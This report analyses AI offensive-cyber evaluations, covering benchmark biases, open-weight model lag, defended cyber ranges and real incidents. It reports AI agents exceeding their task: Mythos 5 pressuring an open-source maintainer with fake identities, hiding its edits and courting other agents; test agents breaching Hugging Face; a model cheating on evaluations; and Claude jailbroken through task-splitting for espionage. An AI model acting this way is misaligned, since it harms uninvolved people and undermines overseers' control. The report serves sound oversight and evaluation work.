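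The researchers work for Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that built alias1, alias0 and CAI, the scaffold used in the benchmark. GPT-5 scored higher than the company's own model, so the researchers did not simply arrange for theirs to win. But a company knows its own model best and may design a scaffold that suits it, so other models might do better with a different scaffold.

Scores on Cybench give some reason to suspect that CAIBench's scaffold understated GPT-5's ability. In CAIBench, GPT-5 solved 28% of the Cybench puzzles and alias1 solved 31%. But GPT-5 scored 73.5% on Cybench when tested by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two tests may have differed in the selection of puzzles, the number of steps allowed or the model's settings, so the scaffold may not explain the whole gap. Still, the 45-point difference between the two tests of GPT-5 is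 much larger than the 18-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 within CAIBench. If CAIBench understated GPT-5's ability on puzzles, it could have done the same on the range exercises, so the claim that alias1 matches the leading models is doubtful.

Another part of CAIBench shows more directly how a tester's choices can favour its own system. In contests where each side attacked the other and defended itself, alias1 in the CAI scaffold scored 2.6 times as many points as the next best system. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues used only two of their ten machines for this comparison, both rated "very easy". They were the only two on which alias1 had beaten GPT-5 in an earlier contest on all ten. The total for alias1 also combined its best scores from four matches, while each rival had played only one. The paper discloses all this, but the figure of 2.6 is misleading on its own. Alias Robotics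 also promotes alias1's performance on ranges in its documentation, *Cyber Ranges*.

The exercises are also a weak test of network attacks. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues describe them as complete networks, but their list of required techniques omits lateral movement. Some exercises involve forensics or analysing a program. Several come from VulnHub, a public library of practice machines, so the models may have seen the solutions. CAIBench gives a rough picture of what models could do in October 2025, but its results are not evidence for or against the rise on AISI's ranges.

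### How far behind are open-weight models?

A developer can monitor and restrict a closed model, but it can't recall an open-weight model after publishing it, and users can remove the safeguards. AISI therefore tracks how long open-weight models take to reach the level of the best closed ones. It matches an open-weight model with a closed model that had similar results and counts the months between their releases.

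In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It based the estimate on its ranges and on 70 shorter tasks, with five attempts per task. The table also includes a result from December.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
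| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Ranges | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | New ranges | Similar to Claude Mythos 5 | About 4.5 months |

The estimate of four to seven months is for the best open-weight model at the time. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on The Last Ones. Both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged more on long attacks than on short tasks, but AISI could not tell whether they lacked a particular hacking skill or had trouble keeping a long plan going. AISI also has far fewer ranges than short tasks, so it treats the range results as weaker evidence.

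AgentCyberRange gives a different impression of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which scored 12.2% on networks, close to Opus 4.7's 15.0%. The two-hour limit and smaller token budget may have held back Opus 4.7, the stronger model. Opus 4.7 also still had its safeguards. Liu and colleagues left out the attempts in which it refused outright, but the safeguards may have made it more cautious in the rest.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, performed clearly better than GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months before Kimi K3, had averaged 16 steps, which again suggests a lag of about five months behind US models. But Kimi K3 also completed the range once in ten attempts, which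 is too close to Mythos Preview's three in ten to show a real difference. By that measure, the lag could have been only three months. Lag estimates based on ten attempts can easily be off by a month or two.

Kimi K3 was much further behind at developing exploits. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs website code. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, whereas the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. A model can therefore be fairly good at moving through a weakly defended network but poor at creating the new tools that a better-defended one might require.

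By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new AISI ranges. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes the first, Doing Life, as a small company network with anti-virus software on every machine and a planted attack route of 23 steps. The second is a harder version of Doing Life, in which the attacker starts outside the network with no login details and the machines are up to date. The third is Zero Energy.

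| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10, average step 20 | 2 of 10, average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10, best attempt reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Each model made ten attempts at Doing Life, so AISI could easily have missed even a twofold difference in their success rates. The similar averages are better evidence that the models are close. Both models failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so those results don't show which is better. AISI did not test exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been furthest behind, so K3.1 Pro may not match Mythos 5 there.

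K3.1 Pro could be more useful to a criminal than Mythos 5. Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos 5, and AISI had to disable its safeguards for the test. AISI used K3.1 Pro as released, and it did not refuse any task. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). If failed attempts cost about the same, an attacker would spend around $140 per success on Doing Life and $420 on the harder version.

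The lag has stayed within AISI's range of four to seven months, but the same lag can mean a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models can. If it doubles every 2.9 months, the tasks would be about 2.6 to 5.3 times as long.

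GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in November 2026. If the lag holds, an open-weight model should be able to do the same between about March and June 2027. This fits Martin's report that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks open-weight models will probably reach the level of today's best closed models during 2027. The forecast assumes that Moonshot and its competitors can keep up with the latest jump as well as they did with earlier ones. AISI warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would match the large gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. K3.1 Pro matched those gains on the new ranges within months.

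## What happens when someone defends the network?

An active defender can stop an attack that might otherwise succeed, but published tests are too small to show how often. In the most realistic of them, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026), a language-model defender kept the attacker out of one network completely. On another, the attacker took over fewer machines but still won. Each result comes from a single run.

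Most tests have no defender, partly because a defender makes a test harder to repeat. Without one, every model faces the same network, so scores are easy to compare. A human security team would be expensive to hire for ten attempts per model, and would learn from each attempt. A language-model defender is cheaper but behaves differently every time. Some commercial platforms don't let testers install a defender. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* notes that Hack The Box has closed its service for live attack-and-defence contests, so nobody can repeat the studies that used it.

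Without a defender, an attacker can scan every machine and guess thousands of passwords without anyone reacting to the alarms. The test can't show whether anyone would have noticed the attack, how quickly they could have contained it, or how well the model would have done if it had to avoid detection. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's conclusion, in May 2026, that its evidence does not show how models would perform against defended company systems. The same limitation applied to Zero Energy, where protective software ran but nobody responded to its alerts.

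### Adding a defender to a cyber range

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* comes from Alias Robotics, the University of Naples and CYBER RANGES, a company that runs military and government exercises. The researchers first tested attackers on undefended networks. Claude Opus 4.5 captured all five flags in a two-machine Hack The Box lab, and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 14 of 27 in a 15-machine lab. On eight networks from MHBench, the collection that Singer and colleagues built to test Incalmo, Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags (41%) in one-hour sessions. Alias2-mini, a small model that companies can run on their own computers, captured none. Opus 4.6 also took over both CYBER RANGES networks, so the researchers used it as the attacker in every defended test.

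The defender was a second agent, running on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini. It watched logs and network traffic, and could add firewall rules, stop programs, change passwords, isolate machines or set up decoys. It began with administrator passwords and a map of the network, while the attacker had to discover everything itself.

The researchers tried three arrangements on two MHBench networks: a defender on one important machine, a separate defender on every machine, and one central defender controlling all the machines.

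| Network | Defence | Flags captured, Opus 4.6 defending | Flags captured, alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | None | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 6 machines | One machine | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 6 machines | Every machine, or central | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| 30 machines | One machine, three placements | 18 to 21 of 30 | 18 to 20 of 30 |
| 30 machines | Every machine, or central | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

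Defending one machine did little because the attacker could use another with the same weakness. The complete defences worked, and the central one cost as little as $1.31 per session. But on the larger network they worked by blocking so many connections that every server became unreachable. The study did not measure whether staff or customers could still use the services, and a real company could rarely accept a defence that took it offline.

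In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents attacked and defended systems in live contests. Defenders patched their systems successfully 54.3% of the time, while attackers gained initial access 28.3% of the time. When defenders also had to keep the service available for a defence to count as successful, their rate fell to 23.9% and their advantage disappeared.

### One attack contained, one only limited

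The two CYBER RANGES networks were more realistic than the MHBench ones. Each defender had a 30-minute head start. The researchers counted the machines on which the attacker gained full control.

| Network | Defender | Session length | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None, first session | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
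| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Health provider and government agency | None, four sessions | 4 to 22 hours each | 3, 8, 3 and 16 |
| Health provider and government agency | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 |
| Health provider and government agency | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 |

On the network shared by a health provider and a government agency, the Opus 4.6 defender used its head start to remove malware left by an earlier intruder and tighten the firewalls. The attacker set off 4,157 alerts in the 32 minutes before the defender identified it. Within another 16 minutes, the defender had blocked it at the firewalls and on the exposed mail servers. The attacker tried for six more hours to get back in but failed.

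The fall from 16 machines to none exaggerates the defender's effect, because the undefended attack took about 48 hours in total. The attacker took over only three machines in its first undefended session, which lasted about four hours.

The alias2-mini defender put its firewall rules on its own machine, watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attack. The network's existing protections, including strong passwords and limits on login attempts, stopped the attacker anyway. So although the Opus 4.6 defender clearly detected and blocked its attacker, that attacker might have failed even without a defender.

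On the technology company's network, the Opus 4.6 defender changed passwords across the company and blocked thousands of login attempts. But it left the factory-set passwords on the monitoring system, whose logs contained the new passwords. The attacker found the new passwords in those logs and took control of the company's account system.

The attacker took over six machines in the defended session instead of 11, the reported 45% reduction. But it also took over only six in the first undefended session, when some workstations had crashed. The claim that the defender tripled the time to compromise is based on the lengths of whole sessions, 12 hours 9 minutes with the defender and 4 hours 11 minutes without. The attacker had already copied the account system's password data about four and a half hours into the defended session, so the defender may not have delayed the decisive step by much.

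Alias2-mini detected suspicious activity on this network in about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took two hours. But Alias2-mini changed no passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker did as well as it had without a defender.

### What the headline figures leave out

According to the study's summary, attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on static ranges and 0% to 55% of the time against defenders. These ranges are not a before-and-after comparison, because the 41% is an average over eight MHBench networks, and the researchers also tested only two of those with a defender. The 55% is the six machines the attacker took over against a defender, divided by the 11 it took over without one. The 0% to 55% range also leaves out results against weaker defences. When only one machine had a defender, the attacker still captured 67% of the flags on the small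 MHBench network and up to 70% on the large one. It captured 85% of the technology company's machines when alias2-mini was defending.

The researchers carried out only four defended runs on the CYBER RANGES networks, one for each combination of network and defender. For MHBench, they list one result per combination and report no repeats. One successful defence in one run gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the true success rate. The researchers acknowledge that defences vary between runs and that single runs are not enough to judge them.

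The paper also lists other limits. The study used one attacker model and few networks, and the defender's instructions were written for Opus 4.6 and not adapted for alias2-mini. During long sessions, a person sometimes had to tell a paused attacker to continue. The attacker also remained noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, so the study probably overestimates how easily a defender would detect a careful intruder.

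Alias2-mini was nearly useless as an attacker, but as a defender it got the same result as Opus 4.6 on three of the four networks. On those three, access and existing protections seem to have mattered more than the defending model's ability. The researchers argue that defended ranges will stay difficult as models improve, because attackers and defenders will improve together. These results give some reason to doubt that, since better models may not help both sides equally.

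### Decoys and detection

Decoys can reveal an attacker and also waste its time. *Perry* (2025) tested them against an attacker running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which stole data in two of ten runs without decoys and in none of 30 with them. Chance alone would put both thefts in the group without decoys about 6% of the time, so this result only suggests that decoys prevented theft. There is much stronger evidence that they distracted the attacker, which spent about 90% of its commands on them.

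*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) separated the effect of decoys from that of fixing the weakness. A small language model attacked a mock web service that leaked a secret key, and it stole the records in all 20 sessions. With the leak removed, it stole them in none of 20. Replacing the leaked key with a fake one also resulted in no thefts in 20 sessions, and it let the system identify the attacker and cut it off in 19 of them. The decoy therefore added detection but did not measurably improve prevention compared with removing the leak. In a separate trial, the system also cut off a legitimate AI agent that used the fake key. A test without ordinary users would not reveal this problem.

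*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) used decoys to contain attackers. Once the system had identified an attacker, it sent all of the attacker's later requests to an isolated copy of the web application. In the experiments with an attacking agent called ARTEX, no real target was compromised, and the grader confirmed successful attacks only on the copy.

### Language models as defenders

In the simulations, trained agents have defended better than language models. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in CAGE 4, a competition scenario in the CybORG simulator. Five agents each defend part of a network while simulated staff try to work. The team loses points when staff can't use a service, whether the attacker or the team itself caused the problem, so the best possible score is zero.

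A team running on GPT-4o-mini scored an average of −2,547, while a team using KEEP, a graph-based reinforcement-learning defender, scored an average of −493. The language-model team also took 104 times as long to run. Each team faced five attackers, with two episodes of 500 steps each.

KEEP had trained on this scenario and its rewards, while the language models had no special training and no information about how the game was scored. GPT-4o-mini was also a small model, chosen for speed. In mixed teams of one language model and four trained agents, o3-mini did better.

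Castro and colleagues also question the score, which measures whether staff can work. An attacker can therefore hold administrator powers without lowering the defenders' score. Against one attacker, the team of language-model defenders scored worse than no defence.

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found further problems in a November audit. Many actions take several steps, and the simulator silently ignores any new order to an agent that is still busy. It also deducts a point for each order to restore a machine, even an ignored one, although the published reward tables don't list this penalty. KEEP normally waits until its agents are free. When the auditors switched off that check, its score fell from −187 to −287, almost entirely because of penalties for restorations that never happened.

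The penalty for restorations also affects comparisons between defenders. KEEP scored 51 points worse than H-MARL Expert, the other trained defender in the audit, but 40 of those points came from KEEP ordering more restorations. The choice of attacker affects scores even more. H-MARL Expert scored −136 against the standard attacker and −843 against one that focused on disrupting services.

Rice and colleagues point out that the language-model defender in the 2025 study had no option to wait and sometimes gave new orders while an earlier action was still running. The simulator would have ignored those orders, so the defender's score partly reflects a rule it had not been told about.

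This probably doesn't explain the whole gap of about 2,050 points. In one of the audit's tests, a program gave orders as fast as it found machines to restore. Sending those orders to busy agents instead of waiting lowered the score by about 547 points per episode, about a quarter of the gap, although the set-up was different. Chance is an even less likely explanation. By the audit's figures, an average over two episodes would have a standard error of about 45 points for KEEP against the standard attacker. KEEP was almost certainly the better defender by this score, but the comparison provides little evidence about current language models or about keeping an attacker out.

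### Do defenders change which attacker is best?

A defender can change which kind of attacker performs best. In NetSecGame, GPT-4 outperformed the Q-learning agent on the larger network when there was no defender, but Q-learning won more often when the researchers turned on the built-in defender.

There is less sign that a defender changes the ranking of language models. GPT-4, Hackphyr, GPT-3.5 and plain Zephyr finished in that order on all three NetSecGame networks, with and without the defender. These are old models, and the defender followed simple rules. In more recent experiments by Shaikh and colleagues, the three language models also finished in the same order on all three defended networks. But that study had no undefended runs, so it can't show whether the defenders affected the order or how much they lowered the scores.

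Detection does not seem to explain the language models' poor results on CAGE-4 in that study. The defender detected gpt-oss an average of 0.28 times per episode, about three times as often as the trained attackers. That average means at least 72% of gpt-oss's episodes had no detection, yet it succeeded in only 2%. Some of its failures may have come from the simulator's handling of busy agents, which also applies to attackers. Rice and colleagues note that the study does not report whether its attackers waited for one action to finish before starting another. The trained attackers could have learned to allow for this rule in training.

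*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* can't show whether a defender hinders some models more than others, because Opus 4.6 was the only model that attacked its defended networks. But GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection in Irregular's tests, so a watchful defender might narrow the gap between them. Testing this would require running both models repeatedly on the same network, with and without the same defender, and checking that legitimate users could still work. Ten runs with the defender and ten without would probably be enough to detect a fall from 100% to 50% in one model's success rate, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. Showing that the defender hindered one model more than the other would usually take many more runs.

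## What do results in simulation say about attacks on real networks?

A model that can break into a realistic simulated company could probably break into some real ones, but nobody knows how many. Since 2025, spies and criminals have used AI agents against real organisations, and models under test have attacked real systems unrelated to the test. Most of these attacks seem to have relied on familiar weaknesses, such as exposed login details, rather than the kind of original research that the Astra models did on Zero Energy.

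### Why a score can mislead

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that test results show the minimum a model can do and let testers predict how it would do on other tasks drawn from the same set. It is much less clear how far its abilities carry over to a different setting.

AISI called its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). That is reasonable for Zero Energy itself, because a better scaffold or a larger budget might have improved the results. But some real companies are better defended, and the same models could do worse against them.

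| Difference from a real attack | Likely effect on the score | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weaknesses | Too high | On Zero Energy and FrontierCyber, which have none, GPT-6 Astra did well and GPT-5.6 Sol mostly failed |
| Small network | Too high | Mixed results from simulators with up to about 1,000 machines |
| No security team | Too high | A few single runs against AI defenders |
| No ordinary users | Could go either way | No direct comparison on AISI's ranges |
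| Safeguards switched off | Too high for the public version | Developers' tests of how often models refuse |
| Limited token budget | Too low | Success rates rose with the budget |
| Simple scaffold | Too low | With Incalmo, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 3 networks to 37 |
| Single attempt | Too low | Three attempts raised GPT-5.5's score from 31.7% to 43.9% |

Researchers have better evidence for the reasons a score may be too low than for the reasons it may be too high, because the former are easier to test. They can raise a budget, change a scaffold or repeat an attempt on the same network, but they can't easily add a thousand employees to a simulation. Employees could make an attack easier, because an attacker can steal their passwords or deceive them, but they might also notice it.

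Scaffolds can change which models look dangerous. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test by Booz Allen, an American consulting company, in which 18 models tried to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap scaffold then closed the gap.

Scores may also be too high because a model has seen the answers in training. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI worried that the models had learned about these flaws in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on it and Sol 5.5%. The new flaws may also have been harder or the scoring stricter, so memory may not explain the whole drop. But the older test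 clearly overstated how well both models could attack new flaws. It also understated the gap between them, which was 21.5 percentage points on the older test and 33.5 on the new one.

Cheating is another problem. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that takes a shortcut its testers overlooked may lack the skill they meant to measure. A real attacker could also take a shortcut, but only if the real network had one.

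Which of these errors is larger depends on the network. Scores may understate the danger to a neglected, unmonitored network, because the limits on budgets and scaffolds are probably the largest source of error there. If the network is well run and has an alert security team, scores may overstate the danger.

### Attacks on real organisations

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a few of them. They told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless.

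Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation or to decide what data to take. The attackers had to check Claude's results because it sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work, or presented public information as secret. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that outside researchers would need to confirm its account.

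By the standard of AISI's ranges, this attack was only partly autonomous. But it shows that a score of zero on such a range can be misleading, because models that could not take over a small, weakly defended network alone were already helping people break into real ones. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, the month it released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which failed all five of its attempts at The Last Ones.

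A year later, such attacks were becoming more common. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen the increase across several sectors since September 2026. The attackers were using scaffolds built for authorised security testing, with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The most prominent scaffold was Artex, apparently the same agent that researchers had contained with decoys. It was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission.

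According to the NCSC, "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and the tools gave attackers no abilities they would not otherwise have had. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper, more persistent and larger in scale. For now, a weakly defended range like The Last Ones may therefore be a better model of real AI-assisted attacks than Zero Energy is.

Three weeks before the NCSC described this increase, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts were not yet seeing exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. Both reports could be right if attackers were mostly using AI on old weaknesses. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, expected attackers to use AI this way on a larger scale, to find and exploit flaws that organisations had tolerated for years.

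### When models under test attacked real systems

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

One of these incidents, in July, involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), agents taking a test called ExploitGym compromised the company's systems, which they had no authority to attack. Their task was to develop exploits for known flaws, so they acted with more autonomy than Claude had in the espionage campaign, where people picked the victims. The incident shows that models available in mid-2026 could break into at least one real technology company.

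Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the attack. It paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, and did not restart one large training run until 28 August.

AISI had a similar incident later that month and disclosed it in August. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of an old cyber range with a new one, in which seven models made 122 runs. The testers had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

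In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also tried to persuade other people to run malicious code, and left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Some later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

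Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of its 35. These counts are a poor guide to how often either model would do so, because the agents that reused Mythos 5's accounts were not acting independently and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort. If the runs had been independent, chance would have produced a gap this large only about 2% of the time.

AISI found no evidence of real harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's ranges have no people who can become suspicious and refuse to cooperate. However, AISI thinks several of the attempts nearly succeeded, because only human vigilance stopped them. The actions began on 25 July, but nobody at AISI noticed the unusual traffic until the morning of 28 July. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of finding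 the cause.

Flaws in the test partly explain this behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone either. But the same behaviour occurred in some runs with correct instructions. AISI could not be certain when Mythos 5 understood that its actions were real, so the incident doesn't prove that the model knowingly attacked anyone.

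Some commentators suspected that the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' models, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That seems unlikely in this case, because AISI has no model to sell and was reporting a failure of its own controls.

AISI stopped the tests, cut off internal access to the most capable models and worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left there. It also began to audit its past tests and planned an independent review by METR. For future tests, it promised that

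- staff would have to justify internet access, which had been the default on its ranges;
- monitoring would run during the test and be able to block actions outside its scope;
- testers would check that the agent could solve each task by the intended route;
- test designs would assume that a capable model might try to exceed its instructions.

Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, also called for real-time oversight. On 1 October, the AI Security Institute published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. On 23 October, it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

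Tighter controls make a test safer but less realistic, since a real attacker can look things up and download tools. The controls could also lower scores, so results from before and after the change may not be directly comparable.

It is unclear whether newer models are less likely to attack real systems during a test, because good behaviour in one test, like skill, may not carry over to another. OpenAI built simulated versions of the hardest ExploitGym tasks that gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of these tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. (OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48% for Sol, seemingly for the same test.) But in September, the AI Security Institute found that, in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more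 often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### What the public versions will do

Most of the highest scores come from models with their safeguards switched off. This is the right way to measure ability, but the public gets models with safeguards on. When GPT-6 Astra launched, ordinary customers could not use the version that got a perfect score on ExploitBench. Their version would help with defensive work such as reviewing code and fixing flaws, but refused more advanced tasks, including writing a demonstration exploit. OpenAI planned to relax these limits for defenders through a separate access programme.

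People can try to trick a model into helping anyway, which is called jailbreaking. In OpenAI's tests of such attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. The share that got through fell by about four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

A persistent attacker could still have a good chance of success. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, at least one of ten would succeed 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). Real attempts are not independent, and GPT-6 Astra may always refuse a request that it has refused once. OpenAI also has separate systems that look for misuse, and the model refuses more requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. But an attacker can keep inventing new tricks. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute described an automated way to produce jailbreaks that worked against the best-defended systems of the time.

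A refusal rate also doesn't show what share of attacks the safeguards would stop. An attacker asks a model for help with many steps, and one refusal might end the attack, or the attacker might do that step without the model. The espionage group got Claude's help by making each step look innocent. Attackers can also switch to an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did not refuse any of AISI's tasks.

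### The National Cyber Security Centre's reading

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on the day AISI published them, in Peter Haigh's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It still warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation, according to KBY Technologies. The NCSC considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some of the networks of larger UK organisations. It was most concerned about organisations that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed standard for basic security, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework.

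This reading seems fair. Zero Energy was better secured than many real networks, although a set-up error helped the models and nobody was defending the network. The NCSC expects that defenders could probably detect such attacks. GPT-6 Astra's mediocre results on Irregular's evasion tasks support this, but AISI was slow to discover its own incident, which shows that a detectable attack can still go unnoticed for days.

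The NCSC says any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. It advises organisations to disconnect systems from the internet if they don't need it, fix flaws in the rest within hours instead of days, and replace or remove exposed systems that they can't update or monitor. It also recommends stronger login methods, tested backups and practice in responding to attacks. This advice isn't new, which makes sense if most AI-assisted attacks still use old weaknesses.

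In September, Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. It judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", which have all their protections in place. OpenAI had rated the model "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. According to Constantin, AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support the rating for both Astra models.

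The disagreement may partly be about what counts as a hardened target. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked a browser whose sandbox was off. In OpenAI's own tests, the model escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. But OpenAI describes those tests as "expert-led", and if the experts guided the model, its success is weaker evidence of what it could do alone. The models had no human help in Zero Energy, so it is better evidence of autonomy, but some of its protections were incomplete, which makes it weaker evidence about fully hardened targets.
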